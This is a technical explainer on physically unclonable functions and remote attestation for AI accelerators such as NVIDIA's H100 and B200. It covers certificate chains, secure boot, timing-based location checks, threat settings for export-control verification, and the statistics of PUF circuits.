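# Physically Unclonable Functions and the Remote Attestation of AI Accelerators

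## What a distant party needs to know about an accelerator

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose output depends on random manufacturing variation that nobody can deliberately reproduce. That output can identify an individual chip. Remote attestation is a protocol in which a device sends evidence of its identity and state to a distant party, which checks that evidence. Both are relevant to the security of AI accelerators, the chips and packages built for AI computation. The most familiar accelerator is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and most of the public evidence concerns GPUs.

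Suppose that a verifier, the party that checks the evidence, is in Toronto and receives a message over the internet, supposedly from a particular GPU in a data centre in São Paulo. The operator, the company that runs the data centre, has physical possession of the GPU, and the verifier does not. The verifier may want to know five things about the GPU, and any one of them can be wrong even when the other four are right.

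| Question | How this one alone can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine product? | A counterfeit slipped into the supply chain early, and the verifier put it on its books as real. |
| Is it the same die that was enrolled? | The operator swapped in another genuine GPU of the same model. |
| What firmware runs on it? | The operator loaded an old release with a known flaw. |
| Where is it? | Somebody shipped the GPU to another country and plugged it in there. |
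| Has anyone physically altered it? | Somebody soldered a probe to the circuit card and left the chip and its firmware alone. |

Enrolment, in the table's second row, is the trusted first measurement of a device, against which the verifier compares later ones. Proof of a chip's identity does not show that nobody has tampered with it, because the chip can keep its identity through extensive physical changes to everything around it. People often confuse these two properties, which are in the second and fifth rows.

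### Hashes, keys and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A device can therefore report a firmware measurement, which is a hash of its code or configuration, instead of sending the data itself.

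To make digital signatures, a device uses a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. It signs a message *M* by computing σ = Sign(*sk*, *M*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *M*, σ), which succeeds only if *M* is unchanged and the signer had *sk*. A valid signature doesn't show what kind of object the signer was, and this causes much of the difficulty with attestation.

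A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer's public key can check a certificate signed by the manufacturer, and so trust the key of a GPU it has never dealt with before. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends as a challenge and uses only once, so that a recorded answer to an earlier challenge can't be reused.

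The usual names for the parties come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its attestation architecture, *RFC 9334* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, has an attester (the device that produces evidence), a verifier (which appraises the evidence) and a relying party (which uses the verdict to make a decision). The verifier and the relying party can be the same organisation. The manufacturer usually fills two supporting roles, vouching for the device's ability to produce trustworthy evidence and publishing reference values, the measurements that a device in good order should report.

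Inside the attester, one part measures another. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer to vouch for it. The rest of the attestation depends on this code, called the root of trust, behaving correctly.

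### One exchange, step by step

The GPU gets its attestation key, the private key with which it signs evidence, in the factory. Either the chip generates the key internally, or the manufacturer generates it outside the chip and copies it in, which adds another place from which it could leak. The manufacturer then issues a certificate for the matching public key.

1. The verifier draws a nonce *n* and sends it to the GPU.
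2. The GPU gathers *m*, the firmware measurements it recorded while starting up.
3. It computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one string follows the other, and returns *m*, σ and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked it.
5. The verifier runs Verify(*pk*, *n* ‖ *m*, σ), using the *n* it sent. An old answer fails here.
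6. The verifier compares *m* with the reference values.
7. The relying party receives the result and acts on it, for example by releasing the key to an encrypted AI model.

The last step, reading the verifier's results, is easy to neglect. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for this kind of hardware, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody reads.

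A pass is good evidence that the GPU is a genuine product, provided that the private key never left it. It is also evidence about the firmware, but the firmware measurements may be much older than the signature. The nonce proves only that the GPU signed after the verifier sent its challenge, and a device can take measurements at start-up and store them until someone asks for them. NVIDIA likewise describes attestation as proof that its GPUs are genuine hardware running authentic firmware.

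To establish that this is the *same* GPU, the verifier needs a record of the individual device's key and some reason to believe that the key cannot move to another device. A manufacturer's certificate used only to identify the brand is not enough. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

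Verifying location also requires timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if an answer arrives *t* milliseconds after the challenge, the responder is at most 300 × *t* / 2 km away. A server in Toronto that challenges an accelerator in São Paulo, roughly 8,200 km away, cannot receive an honest answer in less than about 55 milliseconds. An answer after 60 milliseconds only places the responder within 9,000 km of Toronto, a circle that also includes Europe. If a server in São Paulo receives an answer in 2 milliseconds, the responder is within 300 km of that server. Schemes of this kind therefore use many servers in known places. Delay can only widen the circle, so an operator gains nothing by answering slowly if the verifier assumes the worst.

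Timing the reply also guards against a relay, in which a machine in São Paulo forwards the challenge to the genuine GPU elsewhere and passes back its reply. The detour adds a delay that the timing can reveal. Without timing, the seven steps above would succeed over a relay.

Timing does not protect against a copied key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that an owner who can read the private key can load it onto a second chip and leave that chip behind to answer in place of the first. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) starts from this decoy and names two tools that might extract the key: laser scanning microscopes and focused ion beams, which can cut into and modify a finished chip.

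### What a PUF adds, and what counts as the same device

A physically unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences, much as a sheet of paper can be identified by its fibres. Under a microscope, sheets from the same pad have different fibre patterns, and no paper mill could make a second sheet to match the first. Anyone who photographed the fibres when the sheet was new can recognise it years later. Similarly, transistors made to the same design differ very slightly. A circuit on the chip turns some of those differences into bits, which a verifier compares with a record made at enrolment.

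Engineers devised PUFs to answer one of the five questions, whether this is the same die that was enrolled. A PUF helps against a decoy because a stored key can be copied, whereas the die's physical variation has to be measured on the die itself. The measured result is still data that can be copied, which causes much of the difficulty later on. A PUF can establish genuineness only indirectly, when a manufacturer made the enrolment record and vouches for it. It doesn't provide information about firmware or location by itself. O'Gara and colleagues note that PUFs built from on-chip memory cells don't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. They distinguish these PUFs from a design in which the enclosure around the hardware is itself the PUF.

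"Same device" is ambiguous because an accelerator is an assembly of parts. A die is a single piece of silicon. The package is the sealed unit that holds one or more dies and their memory. In current data-centre GPUs, the computing and memory dies sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that wires them together. The board is the circuit card that holds the package, power supply and connectors. A PUF on the computing die identifies only that die, so the memory, package and board could all have changed since enrolment.

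O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who never breaches the die may still find a weakness where the parts join, take the accelerator apart and reassemble it differently. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. One countermeasure they mention is component pairing, in which the parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination.

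### Who wants the evidence, and against whom

How much any of this evidence is worth depends on who might be trying to fake it.

Cloud tenants, the customers who rent GPUs in someone else's data centre, want to know that the hardware is genuine and runs the right firmware before they hand over data or a model. They worry about other tenants and about the operator's administrators and software. NVIDIA built its confidential computing feature, which isolates and encrypts a tenant's work while the GPU processes it, for roughly this situation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks", such as a snooping device on the link between GPU and host, among the threats the feature covers, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a tenant, because a large cloud company would risk a lot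 and gain little by cutting open a GPU to read one customer's data.

The Trusted Computing Group concedes that a hash of unpublished software gives the customer no meaningful information when a state compels the provider to deploy a compromised build. It also observes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, so customers can no longer assume that the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies.

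Operators use attestation themselves to detect counterfeits and mix-ups in their supply chain. They care about false failures as well as false passes, because one false failure can cause a machine worth millions of dollars to be rejected.

Manufacturers want to recognise their own products when these are returned or found somewhere unexpected. Their adversaries are counterfeiters and sometimes customers. O'Gara and colleagues mention buyers who linked large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms. American exporters may soon have a legal reason to check their products more closely. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require them to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

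For export-control authorities, the adversary is the party holding the chip. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". This requires verifying the chip's identity and location when its operator may have smuggled it. Such an operator has the GPU unobserved for years, controls its power, temperature and network connection, and can buy a few more of the same model to practise destructive attacks on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

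CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend heavily but still do not want to be caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend heavily and do not care who finds out. The setting affects what kind of hardware is enough. A tamper-evident device, which shows signs of intrusion afterwards, can deter a covert attacker if inspectors visit occasionally. Evidence of tampering will not deter an open attacker, so the device must be tamper-responding, meaning that it detects the intrusion and acts on it, for instance by erasing its key.

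States that might sign an agreement limiting AI development have the most demanding requirements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for methods that work even against states determined to hide what they are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and four rely on verification mechanisms built into the chips. A registry is only as reliable as the link between each entry and a physical chip, and device identity provides that link.

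When governments verify each other's accelerators, even the manufacturer is suspect. The enrolment record, the certificate and the root of trust all depend on the company that made the chip, and that company answers to one of the governments involved. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, which they treat as one of six independent layers of checking. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that there may be no entity which all parties would trust with deep access to their AI programmes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding the chip altogether by hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre, and later having the operator show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. A PUF cannot resolve the distrust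 between governments, since someone still has to make the first measurement and the other side has to believe it.

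## How data-centre GPUs prove their identity today

NVIDIA's current data-centre GPUs identify themselves with a private key that NVIDIA stores in the die during manufacture. A PUF would replace or supplement this stored key. NVIDIA introduced this method with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it for the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200.

Few other accelerators offer anything comparable. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in February 2026, covers 44 accelerators that researchers had used in designs for confidential computing. Of these, 34 had no attestation support, and only three vendors (Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA) had deployed a complete system. The sample does not represent today's market, because it includes gaming cards from the early 2010s and simulations of Google's first AI chip.

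### The key and its certificates

A fuse on a chip is a tiny element that the factory can permanently change once to store a bit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 IBM Research and Ohio State University study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, reports that every NVIDIA GPU has its own Device Identity Key in such fuses and a matching Device Identity Certificate. In NVIDIA's patents, only one processor on the die, the Secure Processor or SEC2, can access the key. The company's white paper mentions a key "fused onto the GPU" but does not specify whether the chip generated it or factory equipment supplied it.

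The device certificate belongs to a chain of five. NVIDIA's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioner (the authority that certifies individual GPUs), the device itself, and the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver (the software that controls the GPU from the host computer) supplies the rest.

The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could create its own root and issue a chain of false certificates from it.

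### Starting up

When a GPU powers on, a small security processor on the die starts first, running code from read-only memory. NVIDIA calls this processor the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust, which starts independently of the host's CPU. Some boards have a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which also checks the FSP's firmware.

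Once the FSP is running, the driver sends it a message containing the memory address of a second piece of firmware, along with that firmware's hash, a signature and the public key for checking the signature. If the check succeeds, the FSP starts the firmware, which then authenticates and launches the much larger program that manages the GPU. Because the public key arrives in the same message as the signature, the FSP needs an independent way to recognise the key as NVIDIA's. Otherwise, anyone could sign their own firmware and send their own key with it.

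This process, secure boot, keeps out firmware that NVIDIA did not sign. It offers less protection against firmware that NVIDIA signed and later found to be faulty. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not revoked it. The GPU also measures what it loads, so that a verifier can decide whether to trust that version.

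The GPU makes its attestation key during start-up too. The 2026 study describes the GPU as mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, which amounts to

*k* = *f*(*s*, *h*)

where *s* is the fused secret, *h* is the hash of the firmware and *f* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new attestation key. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) standardises the same pattern, in which a device derives an identity value from a unique secret and the hash of the first code it measures.

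Mixing in the hash limits the damage from bad firmware. If a flawed release leaks *k*, the attacker still does not have *s*, and an update changes *h* and therefore *k*. Because an update may also change the attestation key, a verifier who wants to recognise the same GPU afterwards should record the device identity certificate.

It is not certain what goes into *h*. According to the 2025 paper, an earlier and longer version of the same research, the GPU measures certain security fuses that NVIDIA set at manufacture. If so, the attestation key could stay the same after a firmware update. The newer account fits better with NVIDIA's verifier, which checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

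### The session, the report and the checks

The driver and the GPU's firmware next set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for communication between hardware components. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a value computed from its own secret. Both sides can then calculate the same key, but someone who sees only the two messages cannot.

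On an H100, the driver and GPU derive 44 working keys from this shared secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU. The keys disappear when the GPU resets, so they protect one session and do not give the device a lasting identity.

In NVIDIA's basic arrangement, the verifier is a program inside a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer that the CPU encrypts and isolates from its host. Gu and colleagues found that the signed report the verifier receives from the GPU has 64 measurement records. Each contains the measurement's type and size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the board and used to start the GPU.

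The verifier then checks the certificates, the signature and nonce, and the measurements. It queries NVIDIA's revocation service to confirm that each certificate has not been revoked, and includes a new nonce in each query so that an operator can't replay an answer from before a revocation. It uses the driver and VBIOS versions to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's signatures on the files, and then compares the measurements with the reference values.

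If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start running programs.

Revocation matters more for a GPU's certificate than for a website's, which expires within months. Intel (2026) published a sample result from a Blackwell server in which the GPU's certificate chain expires at the last second of the year 9999. In practice, NVIDIA can withdraw such an identity only by revoking it.

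### Which questions the result answers

NVIDIA's verifier software reports its findings to the relying party as a list of claims. The table matches the main entries in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* to the five questions a remote party may have about an accelerator.

| Question | Relevant claims | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a genuine product? | Certificate status, signature check, `hwmodel` | NVIDIA certified the device and has not revoked it; the model is, for example, GB100 |
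| Is it the same die that was enrolled? | `ueid`, an identifier for the individual GPU | Only which GPU answered; the verifier has to compare this with its own earlier record |
| What firmware runs on it? | Driver and VBIOS versions, `measres`, `secboot`, `dbgstat` | The measurements match NVIDIA's reference values; secure boot is on or off; debugging facilities are on or off |
| Where is it? | None | Nothing |
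| Has anyone physically altered it? | None | Nothing directly |

Another claim records whether the nonce matched. An optional claim lists the GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips, which link the GPUs in a server. This list gives some information about the wiring around the GPU, but it doesn't measure the board or the package.

In Intel's sample, two GPUs of the same model return different `ueid` values, so the result distinguishes individual GPUs. However, the overall pass or fail does not depend on which GPU responded, so it would still be `true` if the GPU were swapped for another genuine one in good order.

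### What changed with Blackwell

Hopper and Blackwell appear to use much the same identity system. Most of the documented differences concern what happens to data after attestation. Blackwell encrypts traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted when several GPUs work together in a protected mode.

Hopper GPUs exchange data with the CPU through bounce buffers, which are areas of shared memory that hold only encrypted data. If the CPU and installed software support two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection itself and do without bounce buffers.

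The start-up sequence may have changed too, but the sources disagree. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's driver code that, beginning with Blackwell, SEC2 can start the main GPU firmware by a process like the FSP's. According to Linux kernel documentation, both generations use the same sequence, which is led by the FSP and does not involve SEC2. Both accounts could be correct, because the documentation covers a different driver, nova-core, which may use only one of the available start-up sequences.

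### What is public and what researchers reconstructed

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and of nvTrust, the tools that perform attestation. The GPU's firmware and the specifications of its security processors are closed. To fill the gaps, Gu and colleagues modified the open driver to record its exchanges with an H100, intercepted calls from the closed software, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They also extracted attestation reports and certificate chains from the running system.

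The account of the certificates and the report therefore rests on direct observation. What happens inside the die is much less certain. The source for the order in which the security processors start is an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP produces the attestation report, but the patents assign that job to SEC2. The 2025 paper labels its description of how SEC2 gets its firmware as speculation.

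Gu and colleagues argue that which processor signs the report makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who already trusts everything in the package. But someone estimating how hard it would be to steal the key would want to know exactly which circuits can read the fuses and what firmware runs on them.

### Whether any of these chips contain a PUF

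There is no public evidence that any NVIDIA data-centre GPU contains a PUF, although the company has worked on them. *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm*, by NVIDIA researchers Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024), presents circuits for use in a hardware root of trust, with the helper data (the public data that corrects a noisy response) in on-chip fuses. NVIDIA's patent *Stability of bit generating cells through aging* covers a way to make PUF cells more reliable by ageing them artificially before enrolment. Neither document names a product that uses the circuits, and the published accounts of the H100 all describe a stored key. Wang and colleagues use the H100 as their example of a stored key and contrast it with a research design that gets its key from a PUF.

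AMD discloses a PUF in its Versal chips, though not in a GPU. Versal chips combine processors with logic that customers can reconfigure, and the *Versal ACAP System Software Developers Guide* (2021) explains how their PUF protects a customer's key. The PUF generates a second key, which is unique to the chip and which nobody can read out. The chip uses this second key to encrypt the customer's key, and the customer can then store the encrypted version in fuses, battery-backed memory or the file from which the chip boots.

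The feature is still current. AMD's *Bootgen User Guide* (2025) specifies 1,544 bytes of helper data for it, and the company revised its Versal technical reference manual as recently as March 2026. In this role the PUF protects a stored secret rather than proving the chip's identity to a remote party, although the same circuit could in principle supply an identity key.

AMD's future GPUs may use Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to adopt such designs. In the version published by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains Caliptra, the device's unique secret comes from a 512-bit seed in fuses. According to the *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a manufacturer must put both the fuses and the device's identity certificate in place before the product is fully operational. Adopting Caliptra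 would therefore give AMD's GPUs an identity much like the one in NVIDIA's, and would not indicate that they contain a PUF.

It is unclear whether other companies use PUFs in their accelerators. The Google chips in Wang and colleagues' survey are simulated versions of the first- and third-generation TPUs, so the survey can't show what Google builds into its accelerators now. It also doesn't establish whether Amazon, Microsoft or Intel use PUFs. A manufacturer can also use a PUF without announcing it.

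### What a fused key depends on

A fused key identifies a GPU only as long as nobody else has a copy. Fuses keep their values when the power is off, so an attacker can take the GPU to a laboratory and work on it for as long as necessary. Programming a fuse also physically alters the chip. Kudva and colleagues say that optical probing cannot detect PUFs because creating the identity involves no such alteration.

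Gu and colleagues treat attacks that open the package as highly impractical, and the 2026 study adds that such attacks are likely to destroy the silicon. That risk is less of a deterrent to an operator with thousands of GPUs, who can afford to ruin several while learning the technique. Each successful attack would reveal only one GPU's key, but the attacker could use it to certify a new attestation key and sign a report containing any nonce and any measurements. Every certificate, signature and measurement check would pass until NVIDIA found out and revoked the certificate.

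Caliptra stores its seed in obfuscated form, so an attacker who reads the fuses also needs the key to decrypt them. Hardware inside the Caliptra block decrypts the critical fuses, according to its designers' presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference. The presentation refers to "class keys", which suggests that many chips share the same key. If so, an attacker who recovered it from one chip could use it against others.

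Even if a GPU's secret key never leaks, at the factory or later, a verifier must still trust the company that certified it. Anyone who controls that company's signing key could issue a certificate for a key that was never inside a GPU, and software with that key could then pass as genuine hardware.

NVIDIA also signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Using another company's verifier does little to reduce this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, checks evidence from Intel CPUs itself but normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, it issues no result. Intel also offers a local verifier for GPU evidence, but this still gets reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA.

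## How manufacturing variation becomes a chip identity

Many of the manufacturing differences that a PUF measures come from the transistor, a switch that starts to conduct when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Manufacturers set the threshold partly by adding impurity atoms, called dopants, to the silicon. A modern transistor is so small that the exact number and position of its dopant atoms affect its threshold, and no manufacturing process controls them individually. The edges of the printed features are also slightly rough. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists both effects among the sources of variation that PUFs use.

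As a result, two transistors with the same design switch at slightly different voltages, and signals take slightly different times to cross two identically designed circuits. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) puts the random part of this variation in delay at 5% or more.

Some variation is systematic and does not help tell chips apart. For example, an error in the mask used to print a circuit appears in every die printed from that mask. Most PUF circuits therefore compare two identically designed parts of the same die. The comparison cancels much of the variation the parts share, including the effects of temperature and supply voltage, and leaves mainly the random differences.

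### From laser light to silicon

The idea of identifying an object by its random structure is older than the PUF. *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, by Herder, Yu and colleagues, describes a Cold War proposal for identifying nuclear weapons. Inspectors would spray a weapon with a thin coating of reflective particles, light it from several angles and record the patterns. They could later repeat the measurement to check whether it was the same weapon.

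In 2002, Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues described an optical device they called a physical one-way function. A laser shone through a small block of epoxy filled with glass spheres, and a camera recorded the resulting speckle pattern. Moving the laser slightly changed the pattern, so one block could produce responses to a huge number of challenges.

As Herder and colleagues point out, someone could detach the block from one processor and connect it to another, which would then pass as the first. Gassend and colleagues avoided this problem by using the chip's own circuits as the random object. They introduced the abbreviation PUF, partly because it was easy to pronounce.

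### Three circuits

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory in a processor's caches. Each cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, which are gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The output of each inverter feeds the input of the other, so the cell is stable only when one output is high and the other is low. When the power comes on, both outputs start low and begin to rise. Because the transistors don't match exactly, one inverter is slightly stronger and its output rises faster. That drives the other output down, which drives the first one higher, until the cell settles at 0 or 1.

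A cell with a large mismatch settles the same way almost every time. If the two inverters match closely, electrical noise determines the outcome, and the bit can change from one power-up to the next. The PUF response is the pattern of bits across hundreds or thousands of cells.

The device has to read this start-up pattern before software writes to the memory, and after the power has been off long enough for the old contents to fade. Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch (2023), in *PUF for the Commons*, found clear traces of old data in a microcontroller after power interruptions shorter than 3 milliseconds, and note that memory can sometimes hold data for seconds. GPUs also contain SRAM, and researchers have read start-up patterns from the SRAM in a real GPU.

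A ring-oscillator PUF measures delay. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. Each trip around the loop reverses the signal, so it keeps switching at a frequency that depends on the delays of the gates and wires. The PUF has many rings of the same design. It runs two of them for the same length of time, counts each one's oscillations, and returns 1 if the first ring was faster or 0 if the second was.

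Early experiments by Gassend and colleagues show why the circuit compares two rings. They programmed identical rings into several field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the customer can configure. Warming an FPGA from 25 to 50 °C changed a ring's frequency by about 5%, enough to prevent identification. When they divided the frequency of one ring by that of another on the same chip, the effect of heat fell to 0.01%. This ratio varied between FPGAs by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the pair of rings. Extrapolating from tests on a few FPGAs, they estimated that ten such measurements could distinguish 10 billion chips.

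An arbiter PUF also measures delay, but it takes a challenge:

1. The circuit sends an electrical signal into two paths at the same moment.
2. The paths run through a row of stages, each controlled by one bit of the challenge. If the bit is 0, the two signals stay on their own paths. If it is 1, they swap.
3. At the end, a small circuit called the arbiter records which signal arrived first and returns 1 or 0.

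The two routes have the same layout, so random variation decides which signal arrives first. Each challenge sends the signals through a different combination of gates and wires but produces only one bit. For a longer response, a designer can build several copies of the circuit or use one copy repeatedly. Herder and colleagues describe a radio-tag chip that expanded one 64-bit challenge into a series of challenges and ran the same arbiter circuit on each.

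### Weak and strong PUFs

A weak PUF has one or a few responses, which the chip uses to derive a key. A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that a verifier can discard each one after a single use.

SRAM PUFs are weak PUFs because the only challenge is turning on the power. Reading more cells gives a longer response, but each cell contributes at most one bit.

Ring-oscillator PUFs are weak too. With *N* rings there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, but the results are not independent. If ring A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. Together, the comparisons give only the order of the rings from fastest to slowest. There are *N*! possible orders, so the PUF can provide at most log₂(*N*!) bits. For example, 16 rings make 120 pairs but provide at most 44 bits.

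The arbiter PUF is called a strong PUF because it accepts too many challenges for an attacker to try them all. A 64-stage circuit accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying every one at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

But "strong" does not mean more secure. Gassend and colleagues observe that the number of physical quantities defining a PUF grows only in proportion to its size. All the responses of a 64-stage arbiter circuit depend on a few hundred delays, and software can learn to predict the responses of a simple arbiter circuit from a sample of them. *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), the first part of the international PUF standard ISO/IEC 20897, rejects "weak" and "strong" in favor of "confined" and "extensive". Most researchers still use the older terms.

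### Measuring the quality of a PUF

A useful PUF gives nearly the same response every time on one chip and very different responses on different chips. Nobody should be able to guess a chip's response by studying other chips of the same model.

Suppose *N* chips each return *n* bits. The Hamming distance HD between two responses is the number of positions where they differ. The four usual measures are as follows.

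| Measure | Formula | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two readings *r* and *r*′ of one chip | HD(*r*, *r*′) / *n* | 0 |
| Distance between the responses *r* and *s* of two chips | HD(*r*, *s*) / *n* | 0.5 on average |
| Bias at one bit position | *p* = (number of chips with a 1 there) / *N* | 0.5 |
| Min-entropy per bit | −log₂ max(*p*, 1 − *p*), averaged over all positions | 1 |

If *r* is the reading from enrolment, the distance between readings is the bit error rate. *Long-term continuous assessment of SRAM PUF and source of random numbers* (2020) calculates this rate by comparing each month's readings with the first reading from the same board.

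Min-entropy measures how hard a response is to guess for someone who knows the statistics and always picks the most likely value. If a response has *k* bits of min-entropy, the best single guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

A PUF's responses can differ between chips by nearly the ideal amount and still be easier to guess than random bits. Suppose that at every position 60% of chips have one value and 40% have the other. Two chips then differ at an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of positions, close to the ideal 50%. But the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits per position, roughly a quarter below the maximum of 1 bit.

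The min-entropy formula also treats every position as independent, so it does not account for correlations between bits. If every second bit were a copy of the one before it, each position could still have *p* = 0.5 and the formula would give 1, the maximum, although the response would hold only half as much information as one with independent bits.

### Can a verifier confuse two chips?

A verifier with a chip's enrolled response can compare a new reading with it and accept the chip if the number of differing bits is within a set limit. If the limit is too low, noise causes the verifier to reject the right chip, and if it is too high, the verifier may accept a different one.

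If a response has 256 independent, unbiased bits and a bit error rate of 5%, the right chip will differ from its record at about 13 positions on average. If the verifier accepts up to 64 differing bits and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting the right chip is around 1 in 10²⁷ per reading. Even at an error rate of 15%, the verifier would reject only about one in 100,000 readings from the right chip. This leaves a wide margin for real errors, which are not fully independent because heat can flip many bits at once.

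A different chip will match each bit with probability ½, so it should differ at about 128 positions. The probability that it differs at 64 or fewer is

*P* = (C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 64)) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 256.

This is the probability for one chip and one record. If a verifier searches a million records for an unknown chip, the chance of a false match rises to about 2.5 in 10 billion. A million enrolled chips also form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is similar enough to confuse is about 1 in 8,000. So 32 bytes of ideal PUF data is enough to tell apart a whole fleet of accelerators. Synopsys, which sells PUF technology, advertises that "a few dozen bytes" of SRAM can give every chip in the world a unique identifier.

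Shared bias and correlation weaken this result by very different amounts. In the table below, the limit stays at 64 differing bits and only the quality of the bits changes.

| Quality of the 256 bits | Chance that a random other chip passes | Expected number of confusable pairs among a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 |
| Independent, with a shared 60/40 bias at every position | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.02 |
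| Unbiased, but every bit appears twice | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,200 |

If every bit is duplicated, only 128 are independent, and thousands of pairs of chips can be mistaken for each other. The 60/40 bias does little harm as long as the verifier only needs to avoid accidental mix-ups.

The bias matters much more when someone is trying to cheat. An attacker who has measured many chips of the same model can submit the most common value at every position. With the 60/40 bias, each bit is right with probability 0.6, and the whole guess passes about 3 times in 10 million, roughly a billion times as often as a guess at unbiased bits. A single attempt would still almost certainly fail, but a verifier could not safely allow unlimited tries.

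### What measurements of real chips show

Researchers have to measure many chips to estimate the bias at each position, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number measured. Kietzmann and colleagues calculate that 100 chips leave an error of about 10%. They read the SRAM of 708 microcontrollers of one model in a French research testbed, which reduced the error to about 3%. The largest earlier SRAM study they cite had 144 devices.

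The correlation between pairs of microcontrollers was low, at 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical patterns. However, the share of chips with a 1 at a given position clustered around 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5. These findings agree, because a 60/40 split at every position would produce a correlation of 0.04. The bias repeated in blocks of 32 bits or multiples of 32, and Kietzmann and colleagues cite earlier work that traced similar patterns to the physical layout of the memory. A designer's choices may also affect the bias. *Impact of Orientation on the Bias of SRAM-Based PUFs* (Abideen, 2023) studied the effect of the memory's orientation on the die.

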